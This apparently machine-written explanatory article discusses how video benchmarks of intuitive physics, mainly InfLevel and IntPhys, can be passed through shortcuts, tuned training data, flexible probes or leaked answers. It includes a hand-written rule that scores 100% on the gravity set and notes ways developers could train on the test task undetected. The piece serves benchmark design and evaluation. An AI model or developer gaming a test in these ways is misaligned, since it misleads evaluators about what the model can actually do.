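# How Benchmark Designers Can Stop Models from Passing Controlled Tests by Shortcuts or Tuned Training Data

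## What a controlled test is and how a model can pass it without the ability

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. AI researchers use benchmarks to compare models with each other and with people. Most benchmarks take their items from varied natural material such as photographs, internet videos or exam questions. A controlled test is a narrower benchmark whose designers build the items to differ only in the feature that one ability should detect, such as whether an object hangs in the air without support. Two or more nearly identical items with different correct answers form a matched set, and a model without the ability should do no better than guessing on such a set.

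Designers build controlled tests because a score on natural material mixes many abilities. A question about a video may call for object recognition, memory and general knowledge. But models can answer many video questions from the question text, a single frame or static appearance alone, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks for such weaknesses. On the 51 benchmarks where they tested the effect of time, models that saw the frames in shuffled order kept a median 96% of their accuracy. Understanding the order of events therefore cannot account for most of what those scores measure.

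Measuring how well a model predicts the next frame of a video does not solve the problem. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) observed in *IntPhys 2019* that prediction error depends on the camera's scale and resolution, and that a model could place every object correctly and still lose marks for colour and texture. They therefore used the error only to choose between possible and impossible videos, which match pixel for pixel in their IntPhys benchmark.

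### Violation of expectation

The matched-video format comes from research on infants, whom psychologists cannot question. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, trace the method to a 1985 experiment. Infants of five and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees until their interest dropped. The experimenters then put a box in the screen's path. In one test event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the hidden box. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees as though nothing were there. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, although they had already seen that motion many times. Researchers interpret longer looking as surprise, and infer from the surprise that the infants expected the hidden object to go on existing.

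Such a reading needs controls, as an experiment from 1993 shows. Infants of four and a half months saw a gloved hand release a box either on a platform or in midair beside it. The box stayed where it was in both cases, and the infants looked longer when it floated. But the two events also differed in the box's position, so infants who merely found a box beside a platform more interesting would also have looked longer. When the experimenters repeated the events with the hand still holding the box in the same two positions, the difference in looking time disappeared.

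Psychologists still argue about the method. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants and found that infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events. They looked about 1.7 seconds longer at events that were unsurprising but looked new. The surprise effect varied with the infant's age and the visual novelty effect with the use of habituation, which is evidence that the two are separate. However, one of two checks for publication bias suggested that the surprise effect is somewhat inflated. Paulus (2022) argues that the method rests on too many questionable assumptions and that infant psychology should abandon it.

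A model has no gaze to time, so its prediction error takes the place of looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, did this with V-JEPA, a video model from Meta that learns by predicting hidden parts of natural videos. It makes its predictions in a learned internal code, not in pixels. The model encodes the frames so far and predicts the code of the frames to come; the researchers then encode the frames that actually follow and measure the distance between the two. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the comparison for a matched pair as

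surprise score = mean error on the impossible video − mean error on the possible video

and count a positive score as a correct answer. The assumption underneath, which *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) spells out, is that a model whose predictions capture physical principles will have lower error on plausible videos. The converse does not follow. Anything that makes the possible video easier to predict, in any corner of the frame, will also produce a positive score.

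Xu and Cai tested how much this matters by marking where and when each violation becomes visible and computing the error only there. For an early checkpoint of a small V-JEPA model trained on infants' head-camera recordings, the local and whole-video scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). On 19 of those pairs, only the whole-video score was right, so the model got credit for something other than the violation. By the end of training, the two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs, but they had also agreed on about 89% before any training, so agreement alone does not show physical knowledge.

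### Frozen models, readouts and probes

V-JEPA was frozen for these tests, meaning that its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were not trained on the benchmark. Freezing keeps the model from learning how the designers made the test items, and some designers require it. Allen AI's *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI* (InfLevel), for example, is for evaluation only.

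A frozen model still needs a readout, the procedure that turns its outputs or internal states into a score for each item. One readout is prediction error, which gives a plausibility score, a measure of how physically possible a video is according to the model. Models that produce only text need a different readout, so Garrido and colleagues gave them both videos of a pair and asked which one was impossible. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes the frozen model's internal states as input.

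The method used to read out a model's internal states can change a score more than the choice of model can. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of probe on the same frozen V-JEPA to label videos as plausible or implausible. The videos came from Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark of paired, near-identical videos with opposite answers. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the averaged internal states, labeled both videos in a pair correctly 47.5% of the time. A small neural network given averaged states reached 87.7%, and a probe given the full sequence of states, including their order in time, reached 95.0%.

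V-JEPA did not change between those figures. The probes, however, were trained on 2,965 pairs of the same kind as the test pairs, and a flexible probe can pick up a regularity in the stimuli as readily as it picks up physics from the model. Punzo and colleagues limit their claim accordingly, noting that probing measures what a classifier can decode from a model, which may be more than the model uses.

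### Shortcuts and tuned training data

A model can earn a high score on a controlled test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, because of something in the stimuli or in the model's training.

A shortcut is a rule that gives correct answers on the test without the ability. In the 1993 experiment, "the box is beside the platform" would have been a shortcut if the experimenters had left out the control. Psychologists call reliance on such cues the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for this effect in 19 benchmarks for language models. They trained simple classifiers on surface features of the questions, mostly counts of single words and word pairs. On several benchmarks the classifiers predicted the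 answers well above chance, although they could not do the reasoning the benchmarks were meant to test. The researchers could not determine whether language models rely on the same cues.

Tight matching removes many such cues, but because one procedure produces all the items, any cue that remains is likely to appear throughout the test. Some designers therefore use a crossed design, which combines every value of one cue with every value of another so that neither alone predicts the answer.

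Two checks help find what remains. One is an untrained-network baseline, the score of the same architecture with random weights. Garrido and colleagues found that 20 untrained networks averaged 58.4% on the videos about support in GRASP, another set of physics tests, where guessing gives 50%. These networks had learned nothing about support, so the videos probably contained clues to the answer, although part of the excess may be because the researchers used whichever length of preceding video scored best. The other check is a partial-input test, which withholds the part of the input that a correct answer should need. Song and colleagues ran such attacks on all 115 of their video benchmarks and defined a benchmark's exploitability as the best attacker's accuracy minus chance. On 35 of the benchmarks, attackers that never saw a frame came within five percentage points of a strong model with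 the full video, or beat it.

Training data can undermine a test even when its stimuli have no flaws. The most obvious case is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews several forms: verbatim copies, paraphrases that text matching misses, datasets derived from the benchmark, and repeated queries to the same hidden test set until the scores reveal its answers. Developers can check for the first few. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

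A developer can pass that sort of check and still have trained on the test task, which means training on data that resembles the test but doesn't contain its items. The term comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Their examples include mixing question-and-answer templates into a language model's early training, and testing different mixtures of training data to keep those that raise benchmark scores. They call the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and don't consider it cheating. They object only to comparing models that have had different amounts of such training.

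That is fair for a broad exam, where practising the task is close to acquiring the skill. It is harder to justify for a controlled test. Suppose a developer trains a model on a hundred thousand rendered videos of boxes on and beside platforms, none of them from the test. The model may learn that unsupported things fall, or it may learn where boxes sit in this style of video, and its test score will be the same. Researchers who study animal behaviour have long faced this problem, and *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) notes that they cannot interpret a test result without knowing the animal's previous training and its familiarity with the apparatus. The training history of commercial models is usually unavailable. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) therefore relies on several changes to the test at once, such as removing the video, removing the question and shuffling the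 options, because each controls for only some of the possible explanations.

### What a guesser would score

The same performance can look good or bad depending on how the designers group the items, so every score needs its own chance level.

| Scoring rule | Random answers | Same answer or score every time |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the impossible video from a pair | 1/2 = 50% | 50%, if the order is balanced |
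| Judge each video of a pair alone; both must be right | 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% | 0% |
| Score four videos; both possible ones must outrank both impossible ones | 2! × 2! / 4! = 1/6, about 16.7% | 0% |
| Score four videos; the two possible ones must have the higher total | 1/2 = 50% | 0%, if ties count as wrong |

The one-sixth comes from counting orders. Four different scores can fall in 4! = 24 orders, all equally likely for a guesser. To pass, the two possible videos must take the top two places, in either order, and the two impossible ones must take the bottom two, in either order. So 2! × 2! = 4 of the 24 orders pass.

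The right-hand column shows why scores sometimes fall below chance. A model that answers "possible" to everything gets half of all single videos right but no pairs. A pair score of 10% therefore means that the model's answers hardly change between the two videos, not that it is systematically wrong about physics. IntPhys uses the rule in the last row for its relative error rate, and the formula Riochet and colleagues print counts an error only when the impossible videos have the strictly higher total. Taken literally, the formula doesn't count ties as errors, so a system that assigned every video the same number would get a perfect result.

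*Winoground* (2022) shows most clearly how much the scoring rule alone can change a result. The test asks a model to match two images to two captions that contain the same words in different orders. Its group score requires both correct image-caption pairings to score higher than both wrong ones, so chance is again 1/6. In *Where Compositionality Hides*, Anudeep and Poddar (2026) report 9% for one version of CLIP, a widely used image-text model. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue that the rule is too strict and require only that the correct matching have a higher total than the swapped one. Under their rule, a similar model, SigLIP-B16, goes from 10.25% to 67%. Most of that increase comes from the rise in chance from 16.7% to 50%, and the new rule also uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image. Still, the model moves from about 6 points below chance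 to 17 above it, so it has some real ability that the strict rule missed.

### What "understanding" means in these tests

A model must beat chance to show understanding, but it can also do so through a shortcut or tuned training data. In the operational sense that a test can check, understanding means still succeeding after changes that break the shortcut but leave the ability sufficient for a right answer. One such change is to have the hand keep hold of the box. If a model has learned that unsupported objects fall, the held box should not produce a surprise response, whereas a model that relies on a rule about the box's position will respond as it did before.

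The change must not add other difficulties. If the new videos are also darker, or show objects that the model cannot recognise, the model may fail for reasons unrelated to falling. A success rules out only the shortcut that the change breaks, a limit that Song and colleagues state for their own attacks. Riochet and colleagues compare their benchmark to unit testing in software, where a programmer checks one component at a time. The benchmark likewise checks one ability, so a system might detect every impossible event and still be unable to connect that knowledge with language.

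## InfLevel: infant physics experiments given to models that may not train on them

InfLevel, short for Infant-Level Physical Reasoning Benchmark, applies the violation-of-expectation method to already trained video models. Allen AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released it in 2022. Luca Weihs led the work with psychologists from the University of Illinois, including Renée Baillargeon, who had worked on the 1985 swinging-screen experiment.

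The benchmark covers continuity (objects do not appear or vanish spontaneously), solidity (solid objects do not pass through each other) and gravity (unsupported objects fall). According to Allen AI, infants detect some violations of continuity by 2.5 months, of solidity by 3.5 to 4.5 months and of gravity by 4.5 months. Adults scored close to 100% in exploratory trials.

Half of the benchmark, InfLevel-Lab, consists of real footage from an infant laboratory, in which a person handles cups, tubes and covers along with small objects such as a crayon or a toy duck. The other half, InfLevel-Sim, comes from AI2-THOR, a simulator of household scenes. The events work as follows:

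- **Continuity:** a cover hides part of the scene and then lifts. An object may have appeared or disappeared underneath.
- **Solidity:** a person moves a cover with an object inside it. If the back of the cover is intact, the object has to move too. In an impossible video it stays behind, as though it had passed through the back.
- **Gravity:** a person drops an object into a cup or tube, which may or may not have a bottom.

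The solidity and gravity videos depend on an opening clip that shows the container, because a viewer cannot see during the main event that its bottom or back is missing.

To test a model, a developer runs it on every video and records a single score for how plausible the model rates each one. Any method of getting this score from the model is allowed. Weihs and Kembhavi, in *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, describe this as checking whether the model treats a video as an anomaly compared with the videos it has seen before.

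Allen AI ran 60 experiments on ten neural-network architectures for video understanding, with several training regimes and several ways of measuring surprise. The 2022 results were at or near chance on all three principles. Some models often gave the impossible event a lower surprise score than the possible one, and Weihs and Kembhavi give the example of a dropped pen that floats. V-JEPA did better in 2025, reaching 62% on the laboratory videos, and a few later models have scored slightly higher.

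### A cup with or without a bottom

The gravity set is the clearest example of a crossed design. The cup either has a bottom or doesn't, and the object either stays in the cup or falls through. Two of the four combinations are physically possible. The table shows the results of applying three rules to all four.

| Cup | Object | Correct answer | Rule 1: a cup with a bottom means "possible" | Rule 2: an object that stays means "possible" | Rule 3: combine both cues |
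|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a bottom | Stays | Possible | Right | Right | Right |
| Has a bottom | Falls through | Impossible | Wrong | Right | Right |
| No bottom | Stays | Impossible | Right | Wrong | Right |
| No bottom | Falls through | Possible | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| **Score** | | | **50%** | **50%** | **100%** |

The two single-cue rules also score 50% when the test compares videos in pairs. If both videos in a pair show the same cup, rule 2 picks the right one for cups with a bottom and the wrong one for cups without one. If both videos show the same outcome, rule 2 gives them equal scores, so its choice is random. Rule 1 fails in the same way, with cup and outcome swapped.

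Rule 2 is a realistic threat because a still object is easier to predict than a moving one. A model that only predicts that objects stay where they are will have a low prediction error whenever the object rests in the cup. It will be right about every cup with a bottom and wrong about every cup without one. Such a model would also have a lower prediction error for a floating pen than for a falling one.

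Garrido and colleagues showed the effect of removing the crossing, although that was not their purpose. They relabelled the gravity and solidity videos as if every cup had a bottom and every tube an intact back, so that the outcome alone decided the answer. Scores rose significantly for V-JEPA and for VideoMAEv2, a model that predicts pixels, but they also rose for untrained networks. Under the new labels, the possible gravity video showed an object at rest, while the impossible one showed it falling and bouncing on a table, which is harder for any network to predict. The researchers therefore advise caution about the higher scores.

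Crossing does not stop rule 3. As an illustration, a programmer could write it by hand:

1. In the opening clip, check whether the background is visible through the base of the cup.
2. After the hand lets go, check whether the object appears below the cup.
3. Give the video a high score if the two answers are the same (both yes or both no), and a low score otherwise.

This program would score 100% without any knowledge of gravity, weight or support, but it would fail if the situation changed. If the object were too wide for the hole, it would stay in the open cup, and the program would label that outcome impossible. If a hand released the object in midair with no cup present, the program would produce no answer.

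Every crossed design has this weakness. The two cues together must determine the right answer, or nobody could pass the test. A designer can therefore make each cue useless by itself, but not the two combined. Adding more cup colours, objects and camera angles does not help, since the program does not use them.

A developer could also find the right rule by trial and error, without thinking about physics. There are only six ways to label two of the four combinations of cup and outcome "possible" and the other two "impossible". Two depend on the cup alone and two on the outcome alone, and these four score 50%. Of the remaining two, one scores 100% and its opposite scores 0%.

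Allen AI acknowledges the problem, writing that tight control "opens the door for designing heuristics that can obtain high performance".

### Training videos that teach the rule

A model can also learn rule 3 without anyone writing it down. A developer could use a simulator to make many videos of objects being dropped into cups, tubes and buckets, some with open bottoms. A video model that learned to predict the next frames of these videos would learn that when the background shows through the base, the object soon appears underneath. On InfLevel, its prediction error would then be high for exactly the two impossible combinations.

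That developer would have followed the rules. As in the earlier example of boxes and platforms, no one could tell from the score whether the model had learned about falling or only about this kind of video. A video of a plate sliding off a table could distinguish these cases, but every video in the gravity set involves a container. AI2-THOR is freely available, so a developer could even produce training videos in the same visual style as InfLevel-Sim.

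Ordinary training data can also overlap with the test unintentionally. V-JEPA's training mix includes Something-Something v2, which has about 200,000 short clips of simple actions. One of its categories, "Uncovering something", is close to what happens in the continuity videos. This overlap does not amount to contamination, and readers can take it into account because Garrido and colleagues list their training datasets.

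### Why even a linear probe is off limits

Allen AI does not allow training or fine-tuning on InfLevel data. The stated aim is to measure what a model "currently understands", not "what a model can learn", as psychologists do with infants. The ban includes linear probes because, according to Allen AI, training even one can confuse physical understanding with "feature extraction and matching".

The gravity set shows how this could happen. Write b = 1 if the cup has a bottom and b = 0 if it has none, and write s = 1 if the object stays and s = 0 if it falls. A video is possible when b = s. Suppose first that a frozen network's internal states contain only these two numbers. A linear probe computes

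score = w₁b + w₂s + c

where training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant c. For the two possible combinations, the scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c. For the two impossible combinations, they add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c as well. Both possible videos therefore can't score higher than both impossible ones, whatever the weights, and the probe fails.

Real networks have thousands of internal values, however, and some of them respond to combinations of features. Add one such value, u, which is 1 when the cup has a bottom *and* the object stays, and 0 otherwise. The probe can now compute

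score = 1 − b − s + 2u

which equals 1 for both possible combinations and 0 for both impossible ones. The network supplied three visual features, and the labelled training videos taught the probe how to match them. Nothing in this requires the network to expect an object to fall.

If a researcher reversed the labels and trained the probe on the claim that objects float in open cups and fall through closed ones, the probe would learn the score b + s − 2u and reach 100% on the reversed test. The same frozen network would then appear to understand normal gravity with one probe and its opposite with another. Prediction error can't be fitted to the labels in this way, because the model makes its prediction before anyone compares it with the outcome.

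Matching is even simpler for continuity, because the probe only has to compare whether an object is there before the cover comes down and afterwards. A probe that learns "same before and after means possible" will pass without representing the hidden object in between.

The ban on training depends on developers' honesty. Allen AI offers the videos for download, and the evaluation script runs on the developer's own computer, so anyone who wants to train on the correct answers can get them. InfLevel has no held-out set to make this harder.

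The ban on training also leaves unclear whether researchers may use test scores to choose settings. Garrido and colleagues picked the length of preceding video that scored best, which used the answers but didn't change the models' weights. They explain that InfLevel has no separate validation set for choosing such settings, and that one would be so similar to the test videos that it would leak information anyway. The choice made little difference on InfLevel because scores were stable across settings. The researchers made the same choice for untrained networks, which averaged 52.5% on continuity, so the procedure and any clues in the stimuli together added only about 2.5 points to the 50% expected by chance.

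### Reading high and low scores differently

No rule can exclude every shortcut, so Allen AI asks researchers to interpret low and high scores differently. A low score "suggests a fundamental failure of the representation to embed physical principles". A high score means little by itself, so researchers must also consider how the model was trained and what assumptions its designers built into the architecture (its inductive biases). For example, a network would pass the continuity test by design if it had a built-in tracker that kept every object on a list until the object visibly left.

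This approach works only if developers disclose their training data and design choices and have not adjusted either to suit the test. The scoring procedure does not enforce these conditions. The file a developer gives to the evaluation script contains the camera position, cover, object, trial type, score, and sometimes the direction of movement, but it has no field for training data.

Later results show how much the training information matters. *Back to the Features* (2025) introduced DINO-world, a video model that predicts the features which a frozen image model extracts from future frames, and compared it with other models on InfLevel:

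| Model | Training videos | Average on InfLevel |
|---|---|---|
| COSMOS-4B | Private set of 100 million curated videos | 44.8% |
| V-JEPA (two sizes) | Mix of three named datasets | 58.9% and 59.9% |
| DINO-Foresight | Driving videos | 62.8% |
| DINO-world | 66 million web videos | 63.7% |

DINO-Foresight scored higher than V-JEPA even though it was trained on videos of traffic, which are very unlikely to have been chosen to teach it how cups and covers behave. Tuned training data is therefore a poor explanation for its score. The score could still come from a simple expectation that things stay as they were, which a model can learn as easily from traffic videos as from laboratory ones.

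If COSMOS had scored well, its result would have been the hardest to interpret, because outsiders cannot check its private dataset for videos of cups. The scores in the table also come from two different measures. The researchers scored COSMOS by how improbable each next piece of the video was under the model, and the others by the distance between predicted and actual features. This difference may explain some of the gap between COSMOS and the rest.

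DINO-world's average obscures a large difference between its scores, which were 88.5% on continuity, 51.1% on gravity and 51.3% on solidity. Object permanence could explain the high continuity score, but so could visual matching. The model may be less surprised when the scene after the cover lifts resembles the scene before. The untrained V-JEPA networks averaged 52.5%, which suggests that crude visual similarity is not enough, but a trained image model could still match the objects before and after without tracking where the object was in between.

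Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, raise a related doubt about earlier tests of V-JEPA. Violations of physics, such as an object teleporting, also depart from the low-level visual patterns of natural video. A model that had learned only those patterns, and no physics, might still rate teleportation as surprising.

### Do frozen tests underrate models?

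A low score may not show a "fundamental failure", and developmental psychologists have raised the same doubt about infants. In *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*, Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) discuss tests in which infants have to search for a hidden object. Young infants may fail these tests even if they know that the object still exists, because the task's combined demands overwhelm their limited capacity to process information. This is one reason psychologists turned to looking time. A frozen video model may likewise fail InfLevel because the test demands something besides an understanding of physics.

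Memory is the best-documented example. When Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on InfLevel, they gave it 32 frames at a time at six frames per second, or just over five seconds of video. They conclude that the gravity and solidity tasks are impossible without the opening clip, and that InfLevel requires more memory than the models they tested have. Without that clip, the crossed design guarantees a score of 50%, however well the model can predict the effects of gravity.

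The scores fit this explanation. One version of V-JEPA averaged 72.1% on continuity, which needs no opening clip, but was not significantly better than untrained networks on gravity or solidity. DINO-world shows the same split, with a wider gap. Showing the model fewer frames per second would let it cover more of the video, but fitting 20 seconds into 32 frames means showing only 1.6 frames per second. An object that drops 30 centimetres lands in about a quarter of a second, so the fall would usually happen between two frames.

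A model that has forgotten the cup has failed at memory, so its gravity score is not evidence for or against its knowledge of gravity. Defenders of the test can fairly reply that the failure still reflects a gap between infants and models, since infants also have to remember the cup and manage to do so.

A weaker objection is that the footage is unfamiliar to the models. Few training videos show a person in a laboratory demonstrating cups with their bottoms cut out, and *Back to the Features* cites this kind of mismatch, along with the long videos, as a reason to treat such tests as a "sanity check rather than a benchmark". But both videos in a pair are equally unfamiliar, so the effect should largely cancel out when the readout compares them. DINO-world also did well on the continuity videos from the same benchmark, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain why it scored at chance on the other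 two sets, although cut cups and tubes may be less like its training videos than plain covers are.

The way surprise is measured can also hide what a model knows. Xu and Cai give an example from another set of physics videos. The prediction error around the violation correctly identified the impossible video, with a surprise score of 0.0691, but the score averaged over the whole video was −0.0169, which counted as a wrong answer. Across all the pairs, however, measuring surprise only at the violation raised the accuracy of their early V-JEPA checkpoint from 44% to just 47%, so the better-targeted measure uncovered little hidden knowledge in that model.

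Models that answer in text can also score below chance for reasons unrelated to physics. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, did not choose between the two videos in 10 to 15% of cases, for example because it called both plausible. Garrido and colleagues counted these answers as errors. A model that failed to choose 15% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would score 42.5%, compared with 50% for chance.

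These objections weaken Allen AI's 2022 results less than they would weaken a single low score. The 60 experiments used several measures of surprise, so one badly chosen readout cannot explain all the results. The models also failed on continuity, where forgetting an opening clip cannot explain the failures, and later frozen models have passed that part of the test without training on it.

A low score on continuity is therefore reasonable evidence that a model does not use the principle when it makes predictions. It is weaker evidence for what Allen AI's wording implies, that the principle is missing from the model's internal states, because a model might encode the principle without using it. A trained probe, like those of Punzo and colleagues, could test for this, but it would bring back the problem of feature matching.

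## IntPhys: videos matched pixel for pixel, and a model that scored 98%

Unlike InfLevel, IntPhys lets developers train models on 15,000 videos in the same style as the test. To prevent shortcuts, its designers rely on how they built the test videos and on keeping the answers secret. Riochet and colleagues, from research institutes in Paris and Facebook AI Research, released the benchmark in 2018. In 2025, V-JEPA scored 98% on its public development set.

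The videos show simple scenes made with the Unreal game engine. They test three principles: object permanence (objects do not pop in and out of existence), shape constancy (objects keep their shape) and continuity (objects do not teleport).

### Four videos from two beginnings and two endings

Each matched set has four videos. For object permanence, Riochet and colleagues combine them as follows:

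1. There are two beginnings, one with a single object and one with two objects.
2. A screen rises until it hides everything behind it. At that moment the frame looks the same in both cases.
3. There are two endings, in which the screen comes down to show either one object or two.
4. Each beginning continues into each ending at the moment when the screen hides the objects.

| | Ends with one object | Ends with two objects |
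|---|---|---|
| **Begins with one object** | Possible | Impossible |
| **Begins with two objects** | Impossible | Possible |

This is a crossed design like InfLevel's gravity set, so neither the beginning nor the ending predicts the answer by itself. IntPhys adds an exact match between the frames. Call the beginnings B₁ and B₂ and the endings E₁ and E₂. The possible videos are B₁E₁ and B₂E₂, and the impossible ones are B₁E₂ and B₂E₁. Suppose a model gives every frame its own score f and adds the scores up. The two possible videos then have the total

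f(B₁) + f(E₁) + f(B₂) + f(E₂)

and the two impossible videos have the same total. No property of single frames can separate them, whether it is brightness, the number of objects or a flaw in the rendering. Real footage cannot be matched this closely. In InfLevel's laboratory videos, for example, the lighting differs slightly within a pair, as Garrido and colleagues point out.

The frames still come in a different order, and a model can exploit the places where they join. In half of the scenarios, no screen blocks the view, so an object visibly appears or vanishes. A program that measures how much the picture changes between consecutive frames could detect that jump without any notion of an object.

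Riochet and colleagues trained a small network to predict the outlines of objects five frames ahead, and it found these visible cases much easier than hidden ones. On object permanence, its error rate within matched sets was 9% when the change was visible and 49%, about chance, when the screen hid it. It made no errors when the objects were at rest in plain view. Scores on hidden changes are therefore much better evidence of object permanence than scores on visible ones.

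### What the variation blocks

Each principle has 18 scenarios, which combine a visible or hidden change, one to three objects, and three levels of motion. The test contains 200 videos of each scenario, with random shapes, textures, distances, paths and camera positions. This variation prevents a model from passing by checking only one patch of the screen, as it could if the second object always stood in the same place.

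The screen also stays up for a different length of time in different videos. If the timing were fixed, a model could compare the same two frames in every video, such as frames 20 and 80, without tracking the events in between.

Even with this variation, a model could judge a video with one hidden change by counting the objects at the start and end and answering "possible" if the numbers match. The most complex level of motion, "dynamic 2", prevents this by using two violations that cancel each other out.

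| Objects at the start, middle and end | Correct answer | Rule: same number at start and end means "possible" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Possible | Right |
| 1, 1, 1 | Possible | Right |
| 0, 1, 0 | Impossible | Wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | Impossible | Wrong |

Riochet and colleagues suspect people use this rule too. They asked 540 online workers to rate the videos. When the changes in object permanence were visible, the error rate fell from 24% with one violation to 19% with two, presumably because two changes are easier to spot than one. When the changes were hidden, the error rate rose from 29% to 30%. The researchers suggest participants compared the start with the end and missed the disappearance in between, but a one-point difference is weak support for this.

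A program that counted the objects before and after *every* hidden interval would still pass. Such counting is closer to object permanence than the cup-and-bottom rule is to gravity. But the program would also label a video impossible if a person reached behind the screen and took an object away. IntPhys cannot expose that mistake because its scenes contain no people or other agents.

### Relative and absolute error

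A system gives each video x a plausibility score P(x), and the benchmark reports two error rates. The relative error rate compares videos within a matched set:

L_R = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[ Σⱼ P(Posᵢʲ) < Σⱼ P(Impᵢʲ) ]

Here N is the number of matched sets, Posᵢʲ and Impᵢʲ are the possible and impossible videos in set i, and 1[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. L_R is the share of sets in which the impossible videos have a higher total plausibility than the possible ones.

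The absolute error rate puts the videos from all the sets together:

L_A = 1 − AUC

AUC is the area under the ROC curve. To draw this curve, a researcher picks a threshold, calls every video that scores above it "possible", and plots the share of possible videos that pass against the share of impossible ones. Moving the threshold from high to low traces out the curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen possible video scores higher than a randomly chosen impossible one, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random has an L_A of 50%.

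An example with one possible and one impossible video from each of two scenes shows how the two rates come apart:

| Scene | Possible video | Impossible video |
|---|---|---|
| One resting object | −2 | −3 |
| Three moving objects | −6 | −7 |

In each scene, the possible video scores higher than the impossible one, so the relative error is 0%. Pooling the scenes gives four comparisons between a possible and an impossible video. One is wrong because the possible video with three moving objects (−6) scores lower than the impossible video with one resting object (−3), so the absolute error is 25%. With many scenes that differ greatly in difficulty, the absolute error would approach 50% while the relative error stayed at 0%.

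The program that measures change between frames would have this problem. Within a matched set, the possible and impossible videos contain the same ordinary motion, so comparing them leaves only the jump. Across the whole test, a possible video with three rolling objects may contain more change than an impossible one where one small object vanishes. Riochet and colleagues' network shows the same pattern. When they trained it to predict 35 frames ahead, its relative error on visible changes in object permanence was 7%, but its absolute error was 37%.

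A low absolute error does not rule out every shortcut, though. The program that counts objects at every step would score perfectly on both measures, since its answer doesn't depend on how crowded the scene is. And a model with the right expectations can still have a high absolute error if some scenes are hard to predict. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports results for single videos as well as pairs, and also describes single videos as the harder task.

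### Practice videos, a small development set and a server

The 15,000 training videos last about seven seconds each and show only possible events. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI*, a 2023 survey, explains that a model also trained on impossible videos might learn to recognise them by a statistical feature unrelated to physics. A model trained only on possible videos has to learn what normally happens and then detect departures from it.

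The designers supply masks that outline the objects in each test video, but they shuffle the mask labels in every frame. If the labels were consistent, a system could use them to identify each object after the screen came down, and following objects through time is part of what the benchmark tests.

A development set with public answers lets developers choose how to score plausibility and compare designs. Riochet and colleagues deliberately kept it small and asked developers not to train on it. The main test has 3,600 videos for each principle, and the researchers kept its answers on a server. Developers uploaded their plausibility scores and got back error rates.

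Repeated submissions can reveal something about hidden answers, so IntPhys limited each participant to one submission per task per day and 100 per task in total (Meta AI, 2019). With 900 matched sets per principle, a random guesser's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the best of 100 random submissions would be expected to score about 54%. A developer who combined the feedback from many submissions could do somewhat better, but would still score far below 98%.

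The rules do much less to prevent training on the test task. All the objects and textures in the test also appear in the training videos, and Riochet and colleagues released the code that generates those videos so that developers could make more. A developer could also cut these videos at moments when the screen is up and join mismatched pieces, which would produce impossible videos in the same style as the test. No one could detect this from the uploaded scores.

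The server was also temporary, and the page for CodaLab's *IntPhys Challenge* lists a closing date of May 2024. A developer who can't submit to it has only the development set, whose answers anyone can download.

### How V-JEPA reached 98%

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA as a frozen model trained only on natural videos, so it did not use the practice videos. One of them, Emmanuel Dupoux, helped design IntPhys.

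During training, V-JEPA hides large blocks of each video for its whole length. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into an internal code. Another, the predictor, uses this to predict the code of the hidden part. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the correct code from the full video. Training then reduces the difference:

training error = ‖ predicted code of the hidden part − actual code of the hidden part ‖₁

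where ‖…‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences. Predicting codes lets the model ignore details that are impossible to predict, such as the exact texture of moving leaves.

For the test, Garrido and colleagues hid the later frames instead and used the prediction error as the surprise score. On IntPhys, they showed the model the first C frames of a 16-frame window, which lasts about two seconds, and had it predict the code of the rest. They moved the window through the video two frames at a time and averaged the errors.

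The largest model averaged 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel's laboratory videos. The IntPhys figure comes from the development set, where the researchers used 60 pairs for each principle, so 98% means three or four mistakes in 180 pairs. But they also scored the model on the private test set, and its relative error was below 0.3% for every principle, so the high score isn't an accident of a small sample.

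The other models in the study were much closer to chance. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) list IntPhys scores of 59.4% for VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and 55.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They consider the benchmark saturated, meaning the best models leave too little room for improvement. Yet V-JEPA 2, which succeeded V-JEPA and was trained on about ten times as many videos, scored only 87.2%.

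### What untrained networks scored

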